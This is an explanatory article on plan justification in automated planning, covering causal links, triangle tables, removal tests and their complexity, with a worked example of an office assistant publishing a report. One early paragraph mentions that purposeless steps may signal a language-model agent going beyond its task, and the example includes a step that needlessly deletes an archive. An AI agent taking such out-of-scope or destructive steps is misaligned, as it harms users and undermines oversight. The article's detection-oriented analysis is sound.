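# Causal links and plan justification: finding steps in a plan that serve no stated goal

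## Plans, preconditions, effects and causal links

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action in advance. Given a description of the world, a goal and a set of possible actions, a planner (usually a computer program) determines which actions to take and in what order. A plan can reach its goal and still contain unnecessary steps, such as ones that repeat earlier work or change something the goal doesn't mention. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, illustrate the mildest case with a plan for making tea, which is to put a tea bag into a cup, boil water in a kettle and pour the water into the cup. If the water is already hot, the boiling step is unnecessary.

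Plan justification studies what makes a step in a plan necessary and how to find steps that are not. It was first used to make plans more efficient, since an unnecessary step wastes time or fuel. It has a second use now that language models send email and move files on people's behalf, because a step that serves no purpose in the user's goal may be a sign that the agent has gone beyond its task. Whether that sign is reliable depends on what counts as a purpose. Planning research represents a step's purpose precisely with a causal link, which records that the step makes true a fact that a later step or the goal requires.

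### Facts, actions and valid plans

A fact is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the report exists". A state specifies every fact that is true at one moment. The simplest way to write it is as the set of true facts, with any fact not in the set taken to be false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end of the plan. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, define a planning problem by its facts, actions, initial state and goals. Each action may also have a cost, which is one by default.

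In symbols, let pre(a) be the preconditions of an action a, add(a) the facts it makes true and del(a) the facts it makes false. The action is executable in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if all its preconditions are among the true facts. Carrying it out turns s into

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

To get the next state, we remove the facts that the action makes false, then add those that it makes true. By convention, all other facts stay the same, so a description of two or three lines is enough to predict the complete next state.

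A step is one occurrence of an action in a plan, so the same action can appear as two different steps. In its simplest form, a plan is a sequence of steps a₁, …, aₙ that leads from the initial state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to a final state sₙ. The plan is valid if each step is executable in the state before it (pre(aₖ) ⊆ sₖ₋₁ for every k) and the goal G holds at the end (G ⊆ sₙ). Because G only has to be a subset of sₙ, the final state may contain other facts and may lack facts that were true at the start.

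*Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different notation, common in current planners. A fact is a pair of a variable and a value, such as a door and "open", and a state gives every variable exactly one value, so setting the door to "closed" automatically makes "open" false. In the set notation, whoever describes the action has to list both changes, and any effect they forget is missing from every state the planner computes. The two notations are otherwise interchangeable here.

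These definitions belong to classical planning, which assumes that actions happen one at a time and always have their listed effects, that the planner has complete knowledge of the initial state, and that nothing except the plan changes the world. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) relaxes several of these assumptions. In its example, a robot has to paint a widget, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and notify a supervisor. The widget has a 30% chance of being flawed, and painting works 95% of the time. The robot can also inspect the widget, which produces a report but does not change the widget. A plan that begins with the inspection succeeds with a probability of about 0.92, while no plan without an information-gathering step does better than 0.7. Yet the inspection makes no fact about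 the widget true, so in the classical account no causal link can run from it to a later step. The same applies to any step that only gathers information, unless the action's description lists the resulting knowledge as a fact.

### A plan in seven steps

In this example, an office assistant, human or software, has to put a report on a website. The goal is a single fact, "published". Three facts are true at the start: "logged-in", "archive" (an old archive exists on the server) and "unlocked" (the site accepts changes). The assistant proposes this plan.

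| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. build-report | logged-in | report | none |
| 2. delete-archive | archive | space | archive |
| 3. lock-site | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 4. unlock-site | locked | unlocked | locked |
| 5. log-in-again | none | logged-in | none |
| 6. publish | report, space, unlocked, logged-in | published | none |
| 7. email-staff | report | staff-told | none |

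An eighth action, compress-images, is available, but the plan does not use it. It has no preconditions, and it makes "space" true, as delete-archive does.

Running through the steps confirms that the plan is valid. Building the report adds "report" to the three initial facts, and deleting the archive replaces "archive" with "space". Locking the site replaces "unlocked" with "locked" and unlocking it reverses this, so the state after step 4 is the same as after step 2. Logging in again changes nothing because "logged-in" is already true. All four preconditions of publish now hold, so it can run and add "published", and email-staff then adds "staff-told". The final state consists of "logged-in", "unlocked", "report", "space", "published" and "staff-told", which include the goal. The loss of the archive does not affect the plan's validity.

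### Partial-order plans and causal links

The numbered sequence orders some steps whose order doesn't matter. For instance, the assistant could build the report before or after deleting the archive. A partial-order plan fixes the order of two steps only where it matters. It has a set of steps, a set of ordering constraints of the form "a before b", and a set of causal links. The constraints must be consistent, meaning that at least one complete sequence satisfies them all.

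Each causal link has a producer, a fact and a consumer. For example, the link from build-report to publish carries the fact "report". Draper and colleagues treat these links as records of decisions about the role that steps play in achieving the goal, and each link amounts to two commitments: the producer must make the fact true, and the fact must stay true until the consumer runs. The second commitment is easy to overlook and causes most of the complications.

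A plan also includes two artificial steps, start and finish. The start step has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts that are true initially. The finish step has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. Initial facts therefore have a producer and the goal has a consumer, so causal links can treat them like any other effects and preconditions. Smith and Peot (1993) take these steps from McAllester and Rosenblitt (1991), whose *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* presents a simplified version of the planner NONLIN. Austin Tate invented causal links for NONLIN in the 1970s.

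Some planners build plans directly from these parts. They begin with only the start and finish steps, pick a precondition that no link supports yet, and link it to a step that makes it true, adding one if the plan has none. They repeat this until every precondition has a link that no other step can break. The resulting plan includes a record of what each step is for. Islam and colleagues point out that a practical alternative is to take a sequence from a fast planner of another type and then work out which of its orderings matter. Such a sequence has no causal links, and neither does the office assistant's list.

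Borrajo and Veloso recover the links by reading a finished plan backwards. Their procedure keeps a list of unmet needs, which at first holds only the goal facts. It starts with the last step of the plan and checks that step's effects against the list. Wherever an effect meets a need, the procedure records a link and crosses the need off. It then adds the step's preconditions to the list and moves to the previous step.

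For the assistant's plan, the procedure begins with email-staff. No step needs "staff-told", so no link leaves email-staff, but its need for "report" goes on the list. Next comes publish, which supplies "published" to finish and adds four needs. Log-in-again supplies "logged-in". Unlock-site supplies "unlocked" and adds a need for "locked", which lock-site meets. Delete-archive supplies "space", and build-report supplies "report" to both publish and email-staff. The start step meets the three remaining needs, bringing the total to ten causal links. Borrajo and Veloso's own table omits links from the start step.

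| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| start | logged-in | build-report |
| start | archive | delete-archive |
| start | unlocked | lock-site |
| build-report | report | publish |
| build-report | report | email-staff |
| delete-archive | space | publish |
| lock-site | locked | unlock-site |
| unlock-site | unlocked | publish |
| log-in-again | logged-in | publish |
| publish | published | finish |

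The table lists log-in-again as the producer of the "logged-in" that publish needs, although that fact was true from the start and no step made it false. A link from start to publish would be equally sound. If we read the plan backwards, we always link a precondition to the latest step that achieves it. The definition in Fink and Yang has the same result, because it says that a step establishes a precondition for a later one if no step in between makes the fact true or false again. This choice is a convention, and a planner building the plan from the goal could have chosen either producer.

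The ten links leave much of the order open. Publish must come after build-report, delete-archive, unlock-site and log-in-again; unlock-site must come after lock-site; and email-staff must come after build-report. Of the 5,040 ways to arrange seven steps, 240 meet these constraints, and all 240 reach the goal. Islam and colleagues measure this freedom with flex, the share of pairs of steps whose order the plan leaves open. Here the constraints fix the order of 7 of the 21 pairs, either directly or through a third step, so flex is two thirds, compared with zero for a strict sequence.

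### Threats

A threat is a step that could undo the fact in a causal link between the link's producer and its consumer. The step must make the fact false, and the ordering constraints must allow it to come between those two steps. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), a plan with a threat may fail to achieve the goal in some of the sequences that the constraints allow, or in all of them. Even if only some fail, whoever executes the plan is free to choose one of those.

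An extra ordering constraint can remove the threat by placing the threatening step either before the producer, which then makes the fact true after the damage, or after the consumer, when the damage no longer matters to that link. These orderings are called demotion and promotion, but the literature does not agree on which is which. *VHPOP* (2011), which describes a planner of that name, uses "demotion" for placing the threatening step before the producer, while Islam and colleagues call that "promotion".

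In the assistant's plan, lock-site makes "unlocked" false, but publish needs "unlocked" to be true. How to remove this threat depends on which step supplies that fact to publish. Suppose first that the link runs from start to publish, because the site was unlocked to begin with. If lock-site falls between them and nothing unlocks the site again in time, the assistant cannot execute publish. Nothing can come before start, so lock-site has to come after publish. The assistant would then publish the report first and lock and unlock the site afterwards, which is also a valid plan. Smith and Peot meet the same limit in a machine-shop example, where gluing two parts together destroys the initial fact that they are loose. Shaping the parts requires them to be loose, so gluing has to wait until after shaping.

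Now suppose, as in the table, that publish gets "unlocked" from unlock-site. Then lock-site can no longer go after publish, because unlock-site comes before publish and needs "locked", which only lock-site supplies. The remaining option is to place lock-site before unlock-site, where the assistant originally had it.

Islam and colleagues distinguish three reasons why one step may have to precede another: the earlier step supplies a fact that the later one needs, it uses a fact that the later one destroys, or it destroys a fact that the later one must make true for a step after that. Lock-site must precede unlock-site for the first and third reasons, because it supplies "locked" to unlock-site and destroys "unlocked", which unlock-site must restore for publish.

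All this can be done by inspection for seven steps, but the general problem is harder. Smith and Peot report that deciding whether any further ordering can remove a given set of threats is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The assistant's plan has no other threats. Delete-archive makes "archive" false, but no other step uses the archive. Unlock-site makes "locked" false, but it is also the only step that needs "locked" to be true. Every precondition has a causal link that no step can break, so the partial-order plan is valid by the usual criterion.

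A reviewer who reads the plan before it is carried out may still have doubts about it. The plan deletes an archive to make room, when compressing some images would have freed enough. It also locks a site and unlocks it again, logs in a user who never logged out, and writes to staff who aren't mentioned in the goal. The reviewer could judge these steps by what their results lead to, by whether the plan would fail without them, or by what they do to the world regardless of purpose. These criteria give different verdicts, so which of the seven steps the reviewer should object to depends on the criterion.

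## The view that a step is justified if its results lead to the goal

A reviewer can find out what lock-site is for by following the causal links forward. Lock-site makes "locked" true, which unlock-site needs. Unlock-site makes "unlocked" true, which publish needs, and publish achieves the goal. On one view, a step is justified if any such chain of links leads from it to the goal. The step is then called backward justified, and any step without such a chain is superfluous.

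One strength of this view is that if a planner built the plan backward from its goal, the chain is its actual reason for including the step. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) reviews how planning systems record why a plan is the way it is, and traces the practice to Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of the early 1960s, which searched for actions that directly addressed an outstanding goal. A chain is also specific, because it identifies the fact a step makes true and the later step that uses that fact, and a reviewer can dispute either.

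Tracing chains also reveals useless steps that depend on one another. Suppose the assistant adds a step that files a record of the staff email and has "staff-told" as a precondition. Removing email-staff alone would make the plan invalid, since the filing step could no longer run. But no chain leads from either step to the goal of publishing the report. Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati (2023) remark in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* that a step a plan cannot do without always supplies something to a later step, but need not lie on a chain that ends at the goal.

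### Triangle tables and the execution of plans

Planners first kept such records for practical reasons. Around 1970, a group at the Stanford Research Institute was working on a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS planned the robot's actions, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. A push could fail, or a box could be somewhere other than where the robot's model placed it, so after every action PLANEX had to work out which part of the plan still needed to be carried out. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson therefore wanted a way to store plans that showed each step's role, including which of its effects were important and why the plan needed them (*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, 1972).

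Their answer was the triangle table. It has a column for the initial facts and one for each step, and a row for each step and one for the goal. The cell in row i and column j lists the facts that step j made true and that still hold just before step i runs. The facts that step i needs are marked. A marked fact is effectively a causal link from the producer at the head of its column to the consumer at the end of its row.

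From the table PLANEX obtains a kernel for each step, which is the set of facts that must hold if the plan is to succeed from that step onwards. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computes the kernels backwards. The last one, Kₙ₊₁, is the goal, and for every earlier step

Kᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ add(aᵢ))

In words, we take what the step itself needs and add whatever the following kernel contains that the step does not supply. The assistant's plan has these kernels:

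| Before | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| 1. build-report | logged-in, archive, unlocked |
| 2. delete-archive | archive, unlocked, report |
| 3. lock-site | unlocked, report, space |
| 4. unlock-site | locked, report, space |
| 5. log-in-again | report, space, unlocked |
| 6. publish | report, space, unlocked, logged-in |
| 7. email-staff | report, published |
| finish | published |

After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the bottom of this list upwards and resumes the plan at the first one that holds. At the start, only the kernel for build-report holds. Once the report exists, the kernel for delete-archive holds too, so PLANEX deletes the archive. All four facts in the kernel for publish are now true, so PLANEX publishes without locking the site, unlocking it or logging in again. The goal then holds and execution stops before email-staff, so four of the seven steps never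 run.

Fikes and his colleagues noticed this benefit only as a by-product. STRIPS occasionally planned an action followed by another that exactly reversed it, and PLANEX skipped both. Fikes also describes an anticipated run in which the robot has a six-step plan for bringing three boxes together. The robot fails to find the first box where its model places it, takes a picture, discovers that the box is already next to the second, and goes straight to fetch the third.

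Borrajo and Veloso use causal links for the same purpose. Their program has the robot watch for every fact in a link. If such a fact becomes true early, the program cancels the links that carry it, drops any step whose results no remaining link uses, cancels the links into that step, and repeats the process backwards through the plan. In their example, a robot has a six-step plan to collect two objects from different rooms. After the first move, another agent hands it the second object. The robot no longer has to grasp that object, prepare it or go to its room, which leaves two steps.

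In simulations of three robot tasks, this repair needed up to a hundred times less computation than making a new plan after every unexpected change. But it also led to some extra actions. In one room-and-object problem with 20 objects, the robot executed 41 actions with repair and 33 with replanning, because dropping steps cannot find a better route. Cancelling a link as soon as its fact is true is also risky, because another step may make the fact false again before the consumer runs. The program therefore still checks whether the remaining plan is executable, and replans if it isn't.

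### Reusing plans and finding conflicts

With the triangle table, STRIPS could also reuse part of an old plan in a new one. To keep only some of the old plan's results, it first erased the marks that belonged to the unneeded final steps. It then scanned the columns from right to left. Whenever it found a column with no marks left, it deleted that column's step and erased the marks in the step's row. In an example from Fikes and colleagues, this reduces a seven-step plan to three steps. Their experiments tested stored plans as a whole, including a procedure that replaced particular boxes and rooms with variables. With stored plans, STRIPS took under five minutes on a three-box task instead of just over 14, and it solved an eleven-step problem that it could not solve without them.

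In Edinburgh, meanwhile, Austin Tate needed to record what each step was for while a plan was still being built. His planner NONLIN generated networks of jobs for projects such as building a house. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, calls its record the goal structure. For every condition in the network, NONLIN stores the job that needs it and the jobs that could make it true, called contributors. In one entry, job 6 needs the scaffolding to be up and job 4 puts it up. The period between the two jobs is the condition's range, and a job that would take the scaffolding down has to go before or after that range.

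NOAH, the earlier planner on which Tate built, could not distinguish the effects that mattered from the rest. If it introduced a job for the sake of a later one, it protected all the first job's effects until the later one had run. As a result, it failed to find an acceptable order for some problems that had one. NONLIN protected only effects with a recorded use, so its record of purposes determines which plans it can find, as well as explaining the finished plan.

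Recording causal links also saves work in McAllester and Rosenblitt's simplified version of NONLIN. The planner only has to protect the links it has recorded, so it doesn't have to prove that a precondition in an unfinished plan will hold in every possible ordering. Their algorithm is also systematic, meaning it never explores the same partial plan twice. Tate's goal structure in NONLIN can list several contributors to a condition, any of which is enough, whereas a causal link has a single producer. The link alone therefore doesn't show whether something else would have supplied the fact anyway.

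Causal links also don't show why the planner chose one producer over another. Polyak and Tate treat causality as only one part of a plan's rationale, alongside dependencies and decisions. In the assistant's plan, the links show that delete-archive makes space for the report, but not why the assistant didn't compress some images instead. That was a decision, which a planner has to record separately. Polyak and Tate describe a program by Hayes (1975) that recorded such decisions when planning journeys. If a door turned out to be locked, the program looked up the decision that had led the robot there, discarded whatever depended on that decision, and kept the rest of the plan.

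### Backward justification

Twenty years after the triangle table, Fink and Yang turned the idea into a formal test. A step is backward justified if it possibly establishes some fact for the goal or for another backward justified step. The word "possibly" matters only for partial-order plans, where the step need only establish the fact in at least one of the sequences the plan allows. The definition is recursive, but each step's justification depends only on the goal and later steps, so we can check the last step first and work backwards.

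The algorithm does exactly that:

1. Take any complete sequence that the plan's ordering constraints allow.
2. Go through its steps from the last to the first.
3. Assume to begin with that the current step is unjustified.
4. Consider the step's effects one at a time.
5. Check whether the step establishes the effect for a later step or for the goal.
6. If it does, mark the step as justified.
7. When the effects run out, check whether the step is still unmarked.
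8. If so, remove it from the plan.

The check in line 5 accepts any later step as a consumer, whether or not that step is justified. This is safe because the algorithm has already removed any unjustified later steps, so the order of removal matters. In the plan with the extra filing step, the algorithm removes that step first. Nothing then needs the email, so the algorithm removes email-staff too.

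When the algorithm runs on the original seven steps, email-staff comes first. The algorithm removes it because neither the goal nor a later step requires its only effect, "staff-told". Each of the other six steps is the producer in at least one of the plan's causal links, so the algorithm keeps all six.

The running time is O(E·|Π|²), where |Π| is the number of steps in the plan and E is the total number of their effects. Roughly, this is because each effect has at most |Π| possible consumers, and at most |Π| steps between the effect and each consumer might make the fact true or false again. The assistant's plan has seven steps and ten effects, so E·|Π|² is 490. If a plan doubles in length and the number of effects per step stays the same, the bound grows eightfold, which is still manageable for plans of hundreds of steps.

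The steps this test flags are also safe to remove. Fink and Yang show that the plan still achieves its goal after the algorithm has removed all of them, so a reviewer who deletes email-staff cannot break the plan as long as the goal and the actions are correctly described. But a step that passes the test may still be useless.

### Chains as explanations

If a chain of links is the reason for a step, it should also serve as an answer to someone who questions the step. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute this kind of answer, the causal-chain explanation, to Seegebarth and colleagues (2012). When the user asks why a step is necessary for the plan to be a solution, the program replies with a sequence of links from the step to the goal. For build-report, it would reply that the step produces the report, publish needs the report, and publish achieves the goal.

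Sreedharan and colleagues extend the method from plans to policies, which specify an action for each state instead of a fixed sequence. In their example, a daily planner tells its user to order donuts before driving to work. The order looks pointless until the user sees the causal chain that connects it to the office. The donuts are a bribe for a security guard, who will let the user park in an executive space and take the executive elevator from there to the office.

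Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on five sets of standard planning problems. Finding the first link of an explanation took less than five seconds on average in four of the sets and about three minutes in the fifth, where the problems had far more facts. The tests measured computing time and had no human participants, so they don't show whether a chain helps anyone understand a plan or spot a bad step. Sreedharan and colleagues expect some valid chains to work better than others for a given user. What the user already believes about the plan is likely to matter too.

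### Credit for the last producer

The user asks whether a step is necessary, but the chain shows only that the plan uses the step's result. Log-in-again has a valid chain to the goal, through "logged-in" and publish, even though the assistant was logged in from the start.

Fink and Yang give a similar example, in which someone has a kettle of hot water and wants a cup of hot water. The plan is to pour the water into the cup and then microwave it. The microwave step is backward justified because it makes the water hot and no later step does, even though the water was already hot. They compare this with two researchers who make the same discovery independently. The second researcher usually gets no credit, but backward justification gives credit to the last step that achieves a result.

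A useless step survives when an earlier producer of the same fact has to stay anyway. Pouring has to stay because it fills the cup, and the algorithm cannot remove the initial state. If the assistant had instead started logged out and logged in twice before doing anything else, the algorithm would credit the second login and remove the first as unused, correctly leaving one login.

One remedy is to count fewer links. Sreedharan and colleagues define a required causal link as one whose fact no other step before the consumer could have supplied, and they base their explanations on these links. Another remedy is to credit the earliest producer whose result lasts until the consumer runs. Under that rule, "logged-in" comes from the initial state, so log-in-again has no link left. The microwave also loses its link to the pouring step.

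Even if we credit the earliest producer, lock-site and unlock-site still count as justified. The initial "unlocked" does not last until publish because lock-site makes it false. Both steps therefore keep an unbroken chain to the goal, although unlock-site only reverses lock-site.

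## The view that a step is justified only if the plan fails without it

Log-in-again has a chain of causal links to the goal, yet the assistant could leave it out and still publish the report. A simpler test is to delete the step and run the rest of the plan. The step is justified only if the plan then fails, so log-in-again is unjustified even though later steps use its results.

Fink and Yang distinguish three strengths of the test, which differ in how much we may remove at once. A step is well-justified if removing it alone makes the plan invalid. It is greedily justified if removing it, along with the steps that can no longer run without it, makes the plan invalid. A plan is perfectly justified if removing any group of its steps makes it invalid.

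### Removing one step at a time

Removing email-staff leaves six of the assistant's steps. Without build-report, publish lacks "report", and without delete-archive it lacks "space". Without unlock-site, the site is still locked when publish is due. Without publish, nothing achieves the goal. Lock-site also passes the test, even though the site would have been open without it. If we delete lock-site, unlock-site cannot run because it needs "locked", and a plan containing a step that cannot run is invalid. Only log-in-again fails the test, because the plan still works without it.

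*Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies* (Fink, 1992) proves that a step passes this test, and so is well-justified, exactly when it makes true a fact that a later step or the goal needs, and that fact was not already true just before the step. The second condition rules out log-in-again.

The later step in this condition may itself be useless, like the one that files a record of the staff email. For whole plans, however, Fink proves that every well-justified plan is also backward justified. If a plan contains steps with no chain to the goal, the last of them supplies nothing that any other step needs, so it can always be removed by itself.

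Steps that can each be removed alone cannot always be removed together, a complication that does not arise when tracing chains. In another of Fink and Yang's examples, someone has a kettle of cold water and wants a cup of hot water. The plan is to boil the kettle, pour the water into the cup and then put the cup in a microwave. The plan still works if either heating step is removed, so neither is well-justified, but if both are removed the water stays cold. A reviewer therefore has to delete steps that fail the removal test one at a time and retest the rest after each deletion. Which heating step remains depends on which one the reviewer tests first.

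Some redundant steps can be recognised without knowing what the actions do. If the same action appears twice in a row, the second occurrence changes nothing, because all its effects already hold. Bachor, Dekker and Behnke (2025), in *Is This Plan Necessarily Redundant?*, study less obvious cases. For example, if the sequence a, b, c, a, b, a, c, g is a valid plan whose last action stands for reaching the goal, then the first c is redundant whatever the preconditions and effects are. They aim to work out unknown preconditions and effects from plans that people have carried out, assuming that those plans contain no redundant steps.

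### Removing a step and whatever depended on it

The plan fails if we remove either lock-site or unlock-site alone. Fink and Yang give a similar plan for boiling water: fill a cup, empty it, fill it again and put it in the microwave. We can't skip only the emptying, because a full cup can't be filled, or only the second filling, because the cup would be empty, but the plan still works if we skip both.

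Their greedy procedure finds such cases by following the consequences of a removal through the plan:

1. Remove the step in question.
2. Find every remaining step that cannot run when its turn comes.
3. Remove those steps as well.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until every remaining step can run.
5. Check whether the plan still achieves the goal.
6. If it does, keep the shorter plan and test its steps in the same way.
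7. If it does not, put everything back. The step is greedily justified.

When we remove lock-site, unlock-site loses its precondition "locked", so we have to remove it too. The site was unlocked from the start, so publish still has all four of its preconditions, and the procedure discards both steps. It also discards log-in-again, as before. If we remove either build-report or delete-archive, publish can no longer run and the plan fails to reach its goal, so the procedure keeps those steps.

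The result depends on which step of the pair we test. If we delete unlock-site, the site stays locked, publish cannot run and the goal fails, so unlock-site is greedily justified as long as lock-site is in the plan. The procedure removes later steps that depended on the deleted one, but it never reconsiders an earlier step whose effect the deleted one undid. A reviewer who tests only unlock-site would therefore conclude that the plan needs it.

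In each pass, the procedure in Fink's thesis removes only the earliest steps that cannot run, instead of all of them at once. A step that cannot run might have destroyed a fact that a later step needs, so removing it first may make the later step executable. For a plan that is a simple sequence, this amounts to running the plan without the step in question and skipping whatever cannot run.

*Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) uses the same procedure for sequences and gives an example of a plan on which it fails. In that example, the facts p and q are true at the start, and the goal is p, q and r.

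| Step | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | k | p |
| 2 | none | p | q |
| 3 | none | r | none |
| 4 | k | q | none |

Only step 3 is necessary, since p and q hold from the start. But if we remove step 1, step 4 cannot run, so nothing restores q after step 2 destroys it. If we remove step 2, nothing restores p after step 1 destroys it, and if we remove step 4, nothing restores q. Every step therefore passes the greedy test, although steps 1, 2 and 4 could be removed together. Nakhost and Müller attribute the failure to overlapping parts of a plan interfering with one another, which a procedure that tracks only lost support does not account for.

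### The cost of each test

Fink's running times are for partial-order plans, where a step must be executable in every sequence that the plan allows. For each precondition, the program checks every step that might make it false against every step that might make it true again in time, so a plan of |Π| steps has up to |Π|² pairs to check. If P is the total number of preconditions, including the goal facts, one check of the whole plan takes time proportional to P·|Π|².

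To find a well-justified version of the plan, the program repeats this check for up to |Π| candidate steps and starts again after each of up to |Π| removals, which gives a bound of O(P·|Π|⁴). The greedy procedure may also need up to |Π| passes for each candidate, so its bound is O(P·|Π|⁵).

Sequences take much less computation to check than partial-order plans, because the program can simply run them. The greedy bound falls to O((P + E)·|Π|²), where E is again the total number of effects. The assistant's six remaining steps have eight preconditions and nine effects, and the goal adds one more fact. The formula for partial-order plans gives 69,984, and the one for sequences gives 648. Nakhost and Müller go through the candidates only once, which takes O(n²·p) for n steps with at most p preconditions each.

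The tests can be ranked by strength when applied to whole plans. Every perfectly justified plan is greedily justified, every greedily justified plan is well-justified, and every well-justified plan is backward justified. The table compares the tests on the original seven steps.

| Kind of justification | Steps removed from the assistant's plan | Time for a partial-order plan |
|---|---|---|
| backward | email-staff | O(E·\|Π\|²) |
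| well-justified | email-staff, log-in-again | O(P·\|Π\|⁴) |
| greedy | email-staff, log-in-again, lock-site, unlock-site | O(P·\|Π\|⁵) |
| perfect | the same four | no fast method known |

### Perfect justification

The remaining steps are build-report, delete-archive and publish. Only publish achieves the goal, and it needs a fact from each of the other two steps, so we cannot remove any group of steps from this plan. The plan is therefore perfectly justified, even though delete-archive destroys the archive, because removal tests don't account for that harm. They also don't compare delete-archive with compress-images, because they only remove steps and never replace them.

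We can check three steps by hand, but a plan of n steps has 2ⁿ − 1 groups of steps we could remove. The six steps left after removing email-staff form 63 groups. Removing any of three groups leaves a valid plan: log-in-again alone, lock-site with unlock-site, or all three steps together. A plan of 50 steps has more than a quadrillion groups.

Fink proves that deciding whether a plan has any removable group of steps is NP-complete, even when the plan is a simple sequence. Running the remaining steps quickly confirms that a group is removable, but no known method finds such a group quickly in every case. Fink and Yang describe deciding perfect justification as NP-complete, which Bachor and colleagues correct. NP-complete problems have quick proofs of a positive answer, whereas a removable group is a quick proof that a plan is not perfectly justified. Deciding whether a plan is perfectly justified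 is therefore coNP-complete, the counterpart for problems with quick proofs of a negative answer, and is just as hard in practice.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a plan. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list up to three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false". A solution gives every variable a value so that at least one condition in every clause holds. Computer scientists already knew that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete.

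Suppose the clauses are "A is true or B is true" and "A is false or B is false", and both variables start out false. The corresponding plan has seven steps and uses four extra facts, which we can think of as seals that are intact at the start. The goal is to satisfy both clauses and have all four seals intact at the end.

| Step | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| set-A | nothing | A is true and no longer false |
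| set-B | nothing | B is true and no longer false |
| reset | set-A and set-B to have run | A and B also count as false; all four seals break |
| use-A-true | A counts as true | satisfies clause 1; restores seal 1 |
| use-B-true | B counts as true | satisfies clause 1; restores seal 2 |
| use-A-false | A counts as false | satisfies clause 2; restores seal 3 |
| use-B-false | B counts as false | satisfies clause 2; restores seal 4 |

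The full plan is valid because, after reset, each variable counts as both true and false, so the last four steps can all run. If reset stays, every other step must stay too, because reset needs both set steps and each of the last four steps repairs a seal that reset breaks. Any shorter plan must therefore leave out reset.

Without reset, each variable has one value. A is true if set-A stays and false if set-A is removed, and the same holds for B. The only "use" steps that can run are those that agree with these values, and they satisfy both clauses only if the values solve the puzzle. For example, the solution with A true and B false gives the valid plan set-A, use-A-true, use-B-false. The same construction works for any number of variables and clauses. The plan has a removable group exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding removable groups would also solve every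 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Nakhost and Müller give a shorter proof for a related task. A plan reduction is a valid plan made by leaving steps out of another plan, and a minimal reduction is the one with the lowest total cost and no redundant steps. They show that finding a minimal reduction is hard even if no action ever makes a fact false. They build a long plan that lists, stage by stage, every action that could have become executable by then. This list contains the shortest plan for the goal, so finding a minimal reduction means finding the shortest plan, which is already a hard problem.

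The greedy test makes no mistakes on plans of this kind, because extra steps never hurt when no action destroys anything. So if a step belongs to any removable group, the plan still works without that step and the later steps that cannot run without it. It is hard to choose, from the many possible reductions, the one with the lowest total action cost. Software can still find minimal reductions of many plans. For example, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp treat the search as a planning problem in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*.

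### Removal followed by reordering

In a partial-order plan, whether a step is necessary also depends on whether we may add ordering constraints after removing it. Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, give an example in which one step supplies two facts, each needed by a different later step. Two earlier steps each supply one of these facts and make the other false. If we remove the step that supplies both, the plan succeeds in some orders and fails in others. The step is necessary by Fink and Yang's standard, which requires the remaining plan to work in every order it allows. But if we may add constraints that rule out the failing orders, the step is unnecessary.

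A program can quickly test whether a plan still works after a step is simply removed, but Olz and Bercher prove that the problem is NP-complete, even for a single given step, if orderings may also be added. The difficulty comes from steps that run after the removed one and could supply what it supplied. Olz and Bercher's algorithm tries every order of these substitutes and handles the rest of the plan quickly, so it is fast when there are few substitutes.

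### Policies

A policy specifies an action for every state, so it has no sequence of steps to delete from. If we erased the action for one state, the agent would stay in that state and never reach the states where the rest of the policy applies. Sreedharan and colleagues still extend the single-removal test to policies, including those whose actions have several possible outcomes, provided the agent can see which outcome occurs.

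Their definition applies to an action in a particular state. We take every sequence of actions by which the policy can lead from that state to the goal, and delete the action from each one. The action is well-justified in that state if none of the shortened sequences can reach the goal, whatever outcomes the remaining actions have. If every action has only one outcome and the policy merely restates a plan, this definition gives the same results as Fink and Yang's test.

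Listing all the sequences would often be impractical, so Sreedharan and colleagues build a modified planning problem with two copies of every fact. One copy tracks the state that the policy takes itself to be in, and the other holds the facts that actions can actually use. The construction works as follows:

1. Start both copies in the state where the policy chooses the action in question.
2. Allow each of the policy's actions only if the tracking copy matches the state for which the policy prescribes it and the usable copy contains its preconditions.
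3. Let every action change both copies, except the one in question, which changes only the tracking copy.
4. Replace any action that has several outcomes with several actions that have one outcome each.
5. Ask a planner to achieve the goal in the usable copy.

The policy then continues as if the action had happened, but no later action can use its results. If the planner finds a solution, the policy can reach the goal without those results. If no solution exists, the action is well-justified. Line 4 lets the planner choose the most favourable outcome every time, so an unsolvable problem means that no combination of outcomes would let the policy reach the goal without the action's results.

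Suppose the assistant follows a policy that builds the report, deletes the archive, emails the staff and then publishes. To test the email, we record "staff-told" only in the tracking copy. Publish can still run because its preconditions are in the usable copy, so the problem has a solution, which means the email is not well-justified. If we test delete-archive instead, "space" is missing from the usable copy and the problem is unsolvable.

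Such a policy could not include log-in-again or the pair lock-site and unlock-site. Log-in-again does not change the state, so the assistant would keep logging in. Unlock-site restores the state before lock-site, so the policy would prescribe lock-site again and the assistant would lock and unlock the site forever.

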